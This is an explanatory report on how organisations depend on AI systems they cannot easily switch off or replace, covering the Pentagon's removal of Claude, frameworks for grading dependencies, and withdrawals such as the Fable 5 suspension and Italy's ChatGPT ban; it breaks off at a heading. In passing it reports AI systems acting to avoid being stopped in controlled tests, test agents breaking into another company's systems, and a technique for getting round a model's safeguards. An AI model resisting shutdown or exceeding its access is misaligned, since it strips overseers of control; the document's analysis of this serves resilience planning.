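# Managing AI systems that an organisation depends on and cannot easily switch off or replace

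## What makes an AI system hard to switch off or replace

An organisation that runs part of its work on an AI system normally keeps the right to switch the system off by cancelling the contract, closing the account or telling its staff to stop using it. But it may not be able to cope with the consequences. A service depends on an AI system when losing the system would degrade or stop the service. Managing such dependencies means knowing where they are, keeping another way of doing the work, halting a running system without causing new damage, and judging when the benefits of a halt outweigh the harm.

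The US Department of Defense took about seven months to stop using one AI model, Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, gave the department six months to remove it. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars its products from the department and its contractors. The deadline passed in late August, but the department did not tell the BBC until 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, published by MyJoyOnline. People familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, in intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran. The department had the legal power to act, and a federal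 appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude mostly because its work had come to depend on the model. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems in February. It was also built into Maven, the Palantir-operated platform that analysts use to organise satellite imagery, drone footage and other intelligence. According to a Reuters story in Air Force Times (2026), Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software, and some staff who had used Claude to query large datasets were back to doing it by hand in Excel. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, recalled in Fortune (2026) a "whoa moment" when its leaders saw how far they depended on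 one supplier with no alternative.

Some of the delay was avoidable. The department has not explained it, but some of the people Reuters interviewed were "slow-rolling" the change because they liked the tool or expected the dispute to end. The accounts also conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that about 90% of the classified work had moved by early September and the Maven work months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with what the BBC's sources said about late September. Sources had told Defense One (2026) that replacing the capability could take twelve months or longer, and one contractor's chief executive told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Use of Claude ended sooner than these forecasts suggested, after a little over seven months, but there is only testimony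 on whether the replacements are as good. Michael says that Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT and find Grok much faster, while a contractor complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

### Who is involved, and where a stop takes hold

In the Maven case, Anthropic and Palantir are both providers, organisations that supply or host an AI model or system. The Department of Defense is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A controller is whoever or whatever may direct a system and stop it. In Maven it may be an analyst, the analyst's command, or the platform's own software, which passes data to Claude and collects the result. Claude is then a subordinate component, a part that works under a controller's direction inside something larger. Developers in the department had also built agents to sift through large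 amounts of data, and they complained to Reuters that they would lose these agents if the supplier changed. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human involvement. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it has direct access to tools such as files, browsers and outside services, so it can take actions as well as describe them.

Even an AI agent's model cannot act by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems, distinguishes the model, which produces output, from the program, which turns output into action. When asked to send an email, a model "emits a request and nothing more", and the program that holds the email account sends the message. In practice, "the program" is usually several pieces of software: one that drives the model, connectors through which the model calls its tools, and the services those connectors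 reach.

The program that carries out a model's output is ordinary software. Whoever controls it can stop it by revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. If a model writes that it will not be shut down, the sentence has no effect unless a program acts on it. Whether anyone can halt a system therefore depends at least as much on what the program is allowed to do and who sets its permissions as on the model's behaviour.

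### Four obstacles

When people say that an AI system "can't be turned off", they may mean that there is no technical means of stopping it, that nobody has the authority to stop it, that stopping it would cause greater losses than anyone will accept, or that the system or one of its components works against being stopped. A system can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a better off switch does not help an organisation that cannot accept the losses from using it.

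An AI system becomes harder to switch off by technical means as it spreads. NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, a story from the news agency AFP, reports that Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, sorts AI systems into three levels when considering how to shut them down. Where one operator fully controls a centralised system, an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice. At the other two levels, AI programs have permission to act on other software, machines or whole systems, and stopping everything is much harder. Nicolas Papernot, who works on computer security at the University of Toronto, gave AFP the extreme case of an AI system used to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Someone would have to interrupt every copy on each device at the same time.

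An AI system can have a means of being stopped but nobody with the authority to use it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent is running a connected oven that overheats while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The oven has no red button that anyone may press, as an escalator does. In larger systems, authority is split between the developer, the deployer and the company that runs the computers. Each can stop a part, but according to Perez, nobody, public or private, has the authority to stop the whole system.

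He also tried to measure which of the two is usually missing. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, since somebody had a practical way to intervene but no clear right to use it. For vehicles, robots and agentic systems, the technical capacity was mostly absent. The language models had to make counterfactual judgements from incident reports about whether a stop "would have been possible", so the split is better read as a pattern than as a set of rates. We can also learn little from it about cases where people were able and entitled to stop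 a system but declined because of what they would lose by stopping it.

The shutdown cost is the harm done by stopping a system, chiefly the loss of its service. A telephone line is a more ordinary example than military intelligence. In September 2025, according to AARP, the American association for older people, automation handled about 1.6 million of the roughly 5.1 million calls to the national number of the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. Turning it off would send close to a third of the calls back to human staff. By then the agency had handled 65% more calls than the year before, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), and in June its field offices had 13% fewer staff than in October 2024. These figures don't measure the harm directly, because field offices are not call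 centres and a bot does not always resolve the calls it handles. But an agency that automates while it shrinks has fewer people to fall back on each year.

Papernot's main point is that stopping an AI agent by cutting off its computing power becomes more disruptive as organisations automate more of their work. This is the bluntest way to stop an agent, and it disrupts little else if the agent runs alone. But when legitimate functions share the same computing power, they stop too. He called the costs and drawbacks "enormous". The distinction between model and program suggests a partial answer, which is to revoke one agent's credentials and leave its neighbours running. An organisation then needs to cut the shared computing power only if narrower stops fail or come too late, though in those emergencies the legitimate functions would still stop.

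The remaining obstacle is a system that acts to avoid being stopped. Theorists reason that it might do so because an agent that has stopped cannot finish its task. Researchers have produced this behaviour in controlled tests, but Perez stresses that the tests show it is possible without showing that it is common, and that there are no figures for how often it happens in real use. This obstacle gets the most attention, but none of the reporting on the Pentagon's seven months suggests that it played any part.

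### Reasons that need no hostile intent

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can't we just unplug it?*, makes the same observation more generally. Officials at the British foreign ministry had asked its author whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. The post sets aside what an AI system might want. It lists six properties that make any system hard to unplug, a quality it calls "un-unpluggability", and gives examples from banks to wildfires.

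| Property | How it frustrates a stop | How it can arise with no hostile intent |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power or influence before people can react | Developers compete for market share |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its growing power, or its harmful direction, until late | Nobody can reliably read a trained model's goals from its inner workings |
| Robustness | The system has many points of failure, and a stop must find and hit each one | Engineers add backups so that the service survives faults |
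| Dependence | Other valuable things would fail with it | Useful systems become foundations for other work |
| Defence | The system can hit back at an attempt to disable it, or deter one | Laws and social norms may come to protect it |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself, spreads or grows | People copy software freely |

The paper groups the six properties by who has a reason to bring each one about. Designers have every reason to build in robustness, and much the same is true of rapidity and dependence while companies compete for customers. A system would have an incentive to develop imperceptibility, defence and expansionism for itself, while its developers' interests are more mixed. These three can also result from human error or malice, or from nobody understanding the model well enough. So three of the six properties come from ordinary commercial engineering, and none strictly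 requires a hostile machine. The paper does not claim that the list is complete, or that a system needs all six properties, since enough of any one will make it hard to switch off or replace.

These arguments are based on analogy and have no data behind them, but the author did predict that dependence would cause trouble soonest. Part of the reasoning is that whatever fails along with a system is valuable to somebody, who then has a reason to resist removing the system. Whether "we" can unplug it therefore depends on who "we" are. The Pentagon fits this fairly well, since Hegseth wanted Claude gone while the staff who were building their workflows on it were slow to give it up. The author also expected emotional attachment to AI systems to create about as much pressure against unplugging them as economic need. The Pentagon reporting has no evidence of this, except perhaps developers' fondness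 for a coding tool.

### Switching off, replacing and restricting

The Pentagon also had more trouble replacing Claude than switching it off. Switching a system off ends its operation. Replacing it means that another system, or a process without AI, takes over while the service continues. A system's substitutability is how quickly and cheaply it can be replaced. Restricting a system keeps it running but slows it down, gives it fewer permissions, or requires a person to approve each action.

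A system that is easy to switch off may still be hard to replace or restrict. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The prompts, workflows, certification and analysts' habits were slow to change. Testing the off switch therefore doesn't show whether an organisation could manage without the system. Anthropic had trouble restricting access in June 2026, when a US order required it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone.

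Restricting an AI system also makes it less useful. One official told Vincent that the department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, does not let users build agents or connect the AI to their inbox, and that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. This is a single anonymous estimate, and it concerns a platform's design limits rather than an emergency measure. Still, it suggests how much a deployer loses by taking away an agent's tools, and why a restriction that looks mild may meet nearly as much resistance as a stop. On the other hand, removing a tool that never had access to anyone's inbox causes less disruption.

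### "Every system can be unplugged"

AI systems run on machines, so a party that controls the machines and accounts a system needs can shut it down, provided the system cannot alter those controls. Nothing the model writes will prevent this. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS told AFP that nobody can switch off "AI" as a whole, but that a specific system will stop if you control the machines and services it depends on. It may even be possible to stop a system without first identifying it. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and halted the intrusion before it knew where the agents came from, according to Perez.

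That statement depends heavily on its conditions, however. Users can rarely switch off an AI system themselves, since turning off a phone does not stop a model running in a corporate data centre. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of AI, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. If copies are running on other people's machines, no single switch stops them all. Switching a system off also does not recall an instruction it has already sent.

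The objection also doesn't address what an organisation loses by shutting a system down. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, told AFP that talk of kill switches encourages the misleading idea that the main danger is a machine with a will of its own, when growing dependence is the more concrete risk. Even if he underestimates the danger from the machines themselves, the Pentagon's experience supports his point about dependence. Its officials knew which model they wanted to remove and had the power to remove it, but Hegseth's order allowed six months. He gave the order the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, when Claude was already part of the intelligence work.

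## Finding and grading the dependencies

The Pentagon had already built Claude into its classified work by the time Emil Michael had his "whoa moment". An organisation can look for such dependencies before a dispute or an outage exposes them. Financial firms have some practice at this, because regulators in Britain and the European Union make them plan for the loss of the systems behind their main services. Jonathan Shelby, who works in computer science at the University of Oxford, extends that planning to AI in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). He calls his procedure the AI Resilience Framework.

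Shelby observes that firms mostly check whether an AI system is accurate, fair and well documented. A system can pass all of those checks and still be the only thing keeping a service running. Model-risk teams and AI committees usually run these checks, while a separate resilience team keeps the list of what each service needs. Shelby says the two sides rarely share a register, but he gives no figures on how common this is.

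### Listing the AI behind each service

A firm starts with its important business services, such as payments or customer support, and lists every AI component each one relies on. The list covers models the firm built, AI features in products it bought, and models it accesses over the internet from an outside provider. A regulated firm already has an impact tolerance for each of these services, which is the greatest disruption it has decided it can accept. Shelby would therefore add the AI entries to the existing resilience register instead of starting a new one.

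The list is often incomplete because firms catalogue whole services, and AI tends to be added within them. A team may add a model to its workflow without telling whoever keeps the register, or a software vendor may add an AI feature to a product the firm bought years ago. Firms can also depend on AI indirectly, and Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises them to map their exposure through service providers that depend on AI tools. The article, written by lawyers, discusses guidance that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's financial regulators, published in October 2026.

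A list of suppliers can also make a firm look more diversified than it is. Suppose a bank buys a fraud screen, a complaints tool and a document reader from three companies, and all three products send their requests to the same model. One outage of that model would disable all three tools. The bank's staff can spot this from its register only if each entry records whose model the product runs on and who hosts it, so that they can sort the list by model as well as by vendor.

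Even a complete register goes out of date. Staff might start using a drafting aid for the occasional letter and, two years later, use it for every letter, without anyone having decided that it should become essential. It matters just as much when the AI system stays the same but the people who used to do its work leave. The FCA tested firms' AI systems in 2026 and found that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as the systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A yearly review would catch some of this drift, and the firm would catch more by also regrading a component whenever it gains users or permissions, or whenever the team that could replace it shrinks.

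### Criticality, substitutability and the four tiers

Shelby grades each dependency on two scales. Criticality, which he reads simply as high or low, is how much the component contributes to an important service and how badly its failure would hurt. Substitutability has three classes:

- A dependency is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider "within acceptable effort and time".
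- It is *degradable* if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI path, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, and stay within its impact tolerance.
- It is *irreducible* if there is no workable fallback, so that the service goes down with the AI.

Together the two grades put the dependency in one of four tiers. Tier 1 needs the most attention.

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What Shelby recommends |
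|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Seek assurance from the provider, plan for continuity and exit, inform the board, and work to make the system substitutable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

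The table has no row for a component that is degradable and of low criticality. Tier 4 seems the natural place for it, since the firm has a fallback and would lose little if the component failed.

Shelby works through three cases from an imagined British financial firm. In one, a language model answers customers' first enquiries. He rates its criticality as high because customers see it and the service relies on it. But the firm's contact centre still has enough staff to take the calls, so the dependency is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. If the assistant works well, the firm might cut the contact centre so far that it could no longer take over. The dependency would then move towards Tier 1, even though the assistant itself hadn't changed. The US Social Security Administration may be losing its fallback in the same way, having automated its telephone line while its workforce shrank.

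In another case, a firm replaced the fixed rules it used for transaction monitoring, the screening of payments for signs of crime, with a machine-learning model and then scrapped the rules. It now has no other way to screen payments, so it has an irreducible dependency in a critical service, which is Tier 1. It could have avoided this by keeping the old rules as a backup, and Shelby suggests that it may still want to build such a ruleset. A review of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the model may well be more accurate than the rules.

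In the remaining case, one outside provider supplies the model behind the customer assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. Losing the provider would disrupt all of these uses on the same day, even though each might look tolerable when graded alone. Shelby therefore also grades the provider as a whole and treats it as a concentration, meaning that many services rely on the same supplier. Looking at the entries together also reveals a problem he does not discuss. If the plans for the assistant and the document reader both rely on the same forty contact-centre staff, each plan may look workable on its own, but the firm cannot carry out both at once.

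These cases, which Shelby calls "stylised", show how to apply the grades but are not evidence that grading helps. He reports no firm that has used the framework, so nobody knows whether two teams would give the same system the same grade, or whether firms that grade their systems cope better with an outage.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to process claims. The insurer has decided that claims processing may run below 50% of normal volume for at most four hours. Replacing the system would take three weeks, and staff working by hand could process 30% of normal volume.

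Three weeks is a realistic estimate for replacing a model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among respondents whose company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month.

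The dependency is irreducible, even though the insurer has a replacement in view and staff who can do the work. The system is not substitutable because replacing it would take three weeks and the insurer can wait only four hours. It is not degradable because the manual path would keep the service at only 30%, below the 50% minimum it needs to stay within tolerance. If claims are a critical service, the dependency is in Tier 1.

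The insurer can get it into Tier 2 by fixing either path:

- It can raise the capacity of the manual path by two thirds, from 30% to 50% of normal volume. Some of the extra could come from simple rules that settle routine claims. The path has to be working within four hours and has to last three weeks, which is a long time for staff to keep up emergency work. Even at 50%, the insurer would finish those three weeks with ten and a half days of claims waiting. The dependency would then be degradable.
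- It can connect and test a second model in advance, so that the switch takes less than four hours. The dependency would then be substitutable.

Neither change gets the system below Tier 2, because claims are still critical. The insurer could also rewrite its tolerance so that 30% counts as enough. That would improve the grade, but customers would wait just as long for their money, so it makes sense only if the original 50% was a mistake.

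The grades are also coarse. If the insurer cut the replacement time from three weeks to three days, the backlog after an outage would fall from almost 15 days of claims to about two. The system would still be in Tier 1, because three days is far longer than four hours. Shelby acknowledges that his scales are qualitative and suggests a numerical score for the time and effort of a replacement. Until there is one, a firm would do well to write the hours and percentages next to the tier.

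The class definitions are also open to interpretation. Shelby ties "degradable" to the impact tolerance, but "substitutable" only to "acceptable effort and time". A manager who thinks three weeks is acceptable for a software project could call the claims system substitutable and put it in Tier 2. It is safer to require that a substitutable system can be replaced within the impact tolerance, because otherwise a system can get the better grade even if its service would spend three weeks below the minimum.

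### When the system runs but gets worse

Firms usually express an impact tolerance as a length of time, such as four hours of outage. This suits a database, which normally either responds or fails. An AI model can respond on time and in the right format while its answers become less accurate. Shelby calls this silent degradation and compares it to what engineers call grey failure, when part of a system is neither fully working nor fully broken.

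His example is a model that scores credit applications. The lender attracts a new kind of customer, and the model scores these applicants less accurately. It still scores every application within the time allowed, so every availability measure looks normal. A tolerance of four hours' outage is never exceeded, because there is no outage, and the lender may go on making bad loans for months.

A model can also get worse because its provider changes it. Panin (2026) collects examples in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control*, though he advocates running open models on one's own hardware and so has an interest in finding them. He cites a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who gave the same prompts to versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. The share of generated code that would run directly fell from 52% to 10%, because the later version added formatting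 that the receiving software could not handle. The code itself may have been no worse, but a service that depended on running it would still have been disrupted.

Shelby proposes extending the tolerance to cover correctness, by fixing in advance the point at which a degraded model counts as failed and the fallback takes over. He does not say where to set that point, but one way is to work back from the harm. Suppose a service makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which the model normally gets 96% right, and the firm decides that it cannot accept more than 1,000 wrong decisions a day. The model must then get at least 90% of decisions right. The firm can check this by regularly running the model on a fixed set of test cases with known answers, which Shelby calls a canary set.

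The alarm should go off before the score reaches the limit. With 400 test cases, chance alone can move a score of 96% by about two points either way. An alarm set at 90% would miss a model whose true accuracy has dropped to 90% about half the time. An alarm set at 93% would catch that model about 97 times in 100, and would rarely go off while the model was healthy. Testing more often also limits how many mistakes go unnoticed. A model at 90% makes 600 more mistakes a day than usual, so a weekly test could let through 4,200 extra mistakes, and a daily test about 600.

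An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Panin cites a 2024 study by Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across model updates. Some correct predictions became wrong even where overall accuracy rose. A firm that cares especially about one kind of case, such as large payments, needs a separate threshold for it.

A fixed test set will catch changes in the model but can miss changes in the customers. Shelby's credit model would still score the old test cases correctly, because neither the model nor the cases have changed. To notice the new applicants, the lender has to compare incoming applications with past ones and have people check a fresh sample of decisions. Even that is slow in lending, because a bad loan may take a year or more to go wrong.

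All of this is harder when the model belongs to somebody else, as Shelby acknowledges, because the firm cannot look inside it and the version may change without notice. The Bank of England set up the AI Consortium in 2025 to discuss such problems with the industry. In the February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members reported limited visibility of performance changes and update schedules, and limited control over changes that vendors make at short notice. A firm can still run its own tests on an outside model, because the tests need only the model's answers, but it will learn of a change only after it has happened and may never learn the cause.

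### How much firms rely on outside suppliers

The most recent official figures on this reliance come from the fourth edition of a survey of British finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, so some of the rise may not be real growth. Most of the detailed results cover only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector.

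Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning most important to them. The 53% figure depends heavily on a few large firms, since the ten biggest users reported 62% of the highly material systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The survey's previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), put the outside share at a third, but of AI use cases, which are not quite the same as systems.

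Eighty-one percent of firms relied on vendor assurances and contracts to oversee their highly material outside systems. A contract may bring compensation after a failure, but it does not keep claims processing running in the meantime. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, which is close to Tier 1 in Shelby's terms. Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of firms had tested their exit plans.

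The same few suppliers turn up repeatedly. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of supplier relationships for those services, and the three largest sellers of access to models accounted for 54% of theirs. The pattern looks similar elsewhere. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an international survey, found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms have more than one provider. They may still be unable to swap one for another, since a firm may use one company's model for coding and another's for customer service, without either being set up for the other task.

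Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI, European Central Bank (ECB) president Christine Lagarde said in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. An ECB study, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), found that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For instance, one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection would both stop if they ran on the same model and its provider went down.

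### What a single firm cannot see

A firm's register can show that three of the firm's services use one provider, but not how many other firms use that provider. Shelby accepts that his framework cannot assess this, and says that only authorities with a view of the whole sector can. EU law already gives these authorities some of the information they need by requiring financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the European supervisory authorities use these registers to identify suppliers that matter to many firms and would be hard to replace. The registers may still miss a model inside another supplier's product, for the same reason that a firm's own list does.

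This blind spot can make a firm's own grades too optimistic. A bank might rate its assistant as substitutable because it tested a switch to a rival model and completed it in an hour, but it ran that test when nobody else was switching. If a provider with thousands of customers fails, many of them will turn to the same two or three rivals within hours, and those rivals may not have the computing power to serve them all. In February, members of the AI Consortium raised a related concern that the concentrated supply of computing capacity could limit how firms respond when a widely used AI service is disrupted. The bank cannot test for this alone, so it has reason to keep a fallback that needs no AI provider, even for a system it has graded as substitutable.

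## What it has cost to withdraw AI systems in use

When a firm grades a dependency, it predicts what would happen if the AI system became unavailable. Systems do sometimes become unavailable, because a government bans them, their provider withdraws them or they break down. Users have mostly coped better than talk of dependence suggests, but most of these withdrawals were short, and most users had something similar to use instead.

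### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that work on defending computer systems. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US export-control directive that suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Users lost access without warning, including British customers described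 in an article on Mondaq.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and this worried the government. Anthropic argued that the flaw was too minor to justify recalling the model, but it complied. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day.

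The model was slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to measure what software developers lost. The study followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and had never used Fable 5. Any other change in those weeks, such as a holiday, should have affected both groups. All of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which by default records which model helped with each piece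 of work. Hua counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that somebody then accepts, or "merges".

The developers switched within a day. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named it and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. The weaker model made little visible difference. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect may be zero. The developers did not slow down either. Each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

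This is good evidence that people can change models quickly, but weak evidence about dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and nobody had time to become dependent on it. Its users went back to a model from the same provider that was already installed in the same tool and had itself been out for only two weeks. In Shelby's terms, the dependency was substitutable.

The measure is also crude. These developers were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, the developers who wrote them did 95% of the merging themselves. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied with the code, but not that anyone else had checked it. If developers had to correct the weaker model more, the extra effort would show up only if it also reduced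 the number of pull requests.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model can already do. This fits the data from after 1 July, when Fable 5 was back but only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named it. But Fable 5 was also harder to use by then. Subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and had to buy credits after that, and the new classifier interrupted more of their ordinary work. Some of them may have wanted to use Fable 5 again but been put off by these restrictions and charges.

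Customers who did lose money had little chance of recovering it from Anthropic. The company's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the consequences. Mondaq advises considering older models for business processes, because governments are more likely to order companies to withdraw the newest and most powerful ones. The June order left all of Anthropic's older models running, which is consistent with that advice.

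### What cyber-defenders lost

The organisations using Mythos 5 appear to have been worse affected. Anthropic claims that the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other, which would mean they had no equal replacement for at least two weeks. The evidence of how this affected them is indirect. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single release. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs. The two searches may have differed in effort and in what they counted, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the model. Still, a defender forced to use a weaker model may find far fewer flaws.

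Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions, on the grounds that they slowed down the people who fix flaws before hackers exploit them. How much harm a delay of two or three weeks does depends on whether an attacker finds the same flaw in that time, which the letter does not establish. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find every vulnerability in the Amazon report, which suggests that the loss was small for easy flaws. Anthropic was contesting the order and had a reason to stress this result, which is not evidence about the difficult flaws for which defenders wanted Mythos 5.

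Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the order would put people off relying on US companies and push them towards Chinese models. If he is right, one short withdrawal could affect which suppliers foreign organisations are willing to depend on long after the service has recovered.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT entirely over privacy concerns. It did so without warning, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns.

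Economists have used Italy's ban to study developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results within three weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. A year later they replaced it with a larger paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code*, by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), studied the ban over four months. All three papers compare the change in Italy with the change in neighbouring or similar countries.

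| Study | Users and period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France; the first two working days of the ban against the same days a week earlier | Users affiliated with an organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a software release, but recovered within days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain; four working days before and four after | No significant change in overall output; users closed fewer issues, such as bug reports |
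| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal; eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after | Code production fell by 6.4% |

The 50% figure refers to software releases, which are rare. On a given day, the chance that one of these users published a release fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%, and broader measures of the same users' output did not change significantly. The second version found no overall effect on output, but it found that Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue on a given day, routine work that a chatbot might well speed up.

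The studies disagree about how the ban affected beginners. In the second version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of the time gave wrong answers that beginners could not spot. Bonabi and colleagues, however, found that beginners lost the most output. The studies covered different periods, which may explain some of the disagreement, because the improvement that Kreitmeir and Raschky found began to shrink later in the first week.

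The longer study is more useful for judging dependence because software projects take weeks or months, so a developer can finish work already under way before missing the tool. Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers took up new programming languages 8.4% less over the longer period, a loss that a firm would miss if it tracked only its output during an outage.

Even so, the ban was easy to work around. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. Bonabi and colleagues argue, based on their own checks, that such workarounds made little difference to their estimate. The larger problem with using the 6.4% figure now is its age. In early 2023, developers used ChatGPT to answer questions, so those who lost it still had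 all their code and knew where their work stood. Developers who now hand whole tasks to agents may lose more if those agents are withdrawn.

The effect on share prices was much larger. Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Washington University in St. Louis (2023), where some of the research took place, presented the study as evidence that the ban had reduced firms' productivity.

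A month of lost work can't account for a fall of that size. A firm worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors must have been pricing in something more lasting, perhaps a longer ban or stricter regulation. The 9% reflects what investors feared, so it would be a mistake to use it as the cost of a month without ChatGPT.

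### Hours and days without a chatbot

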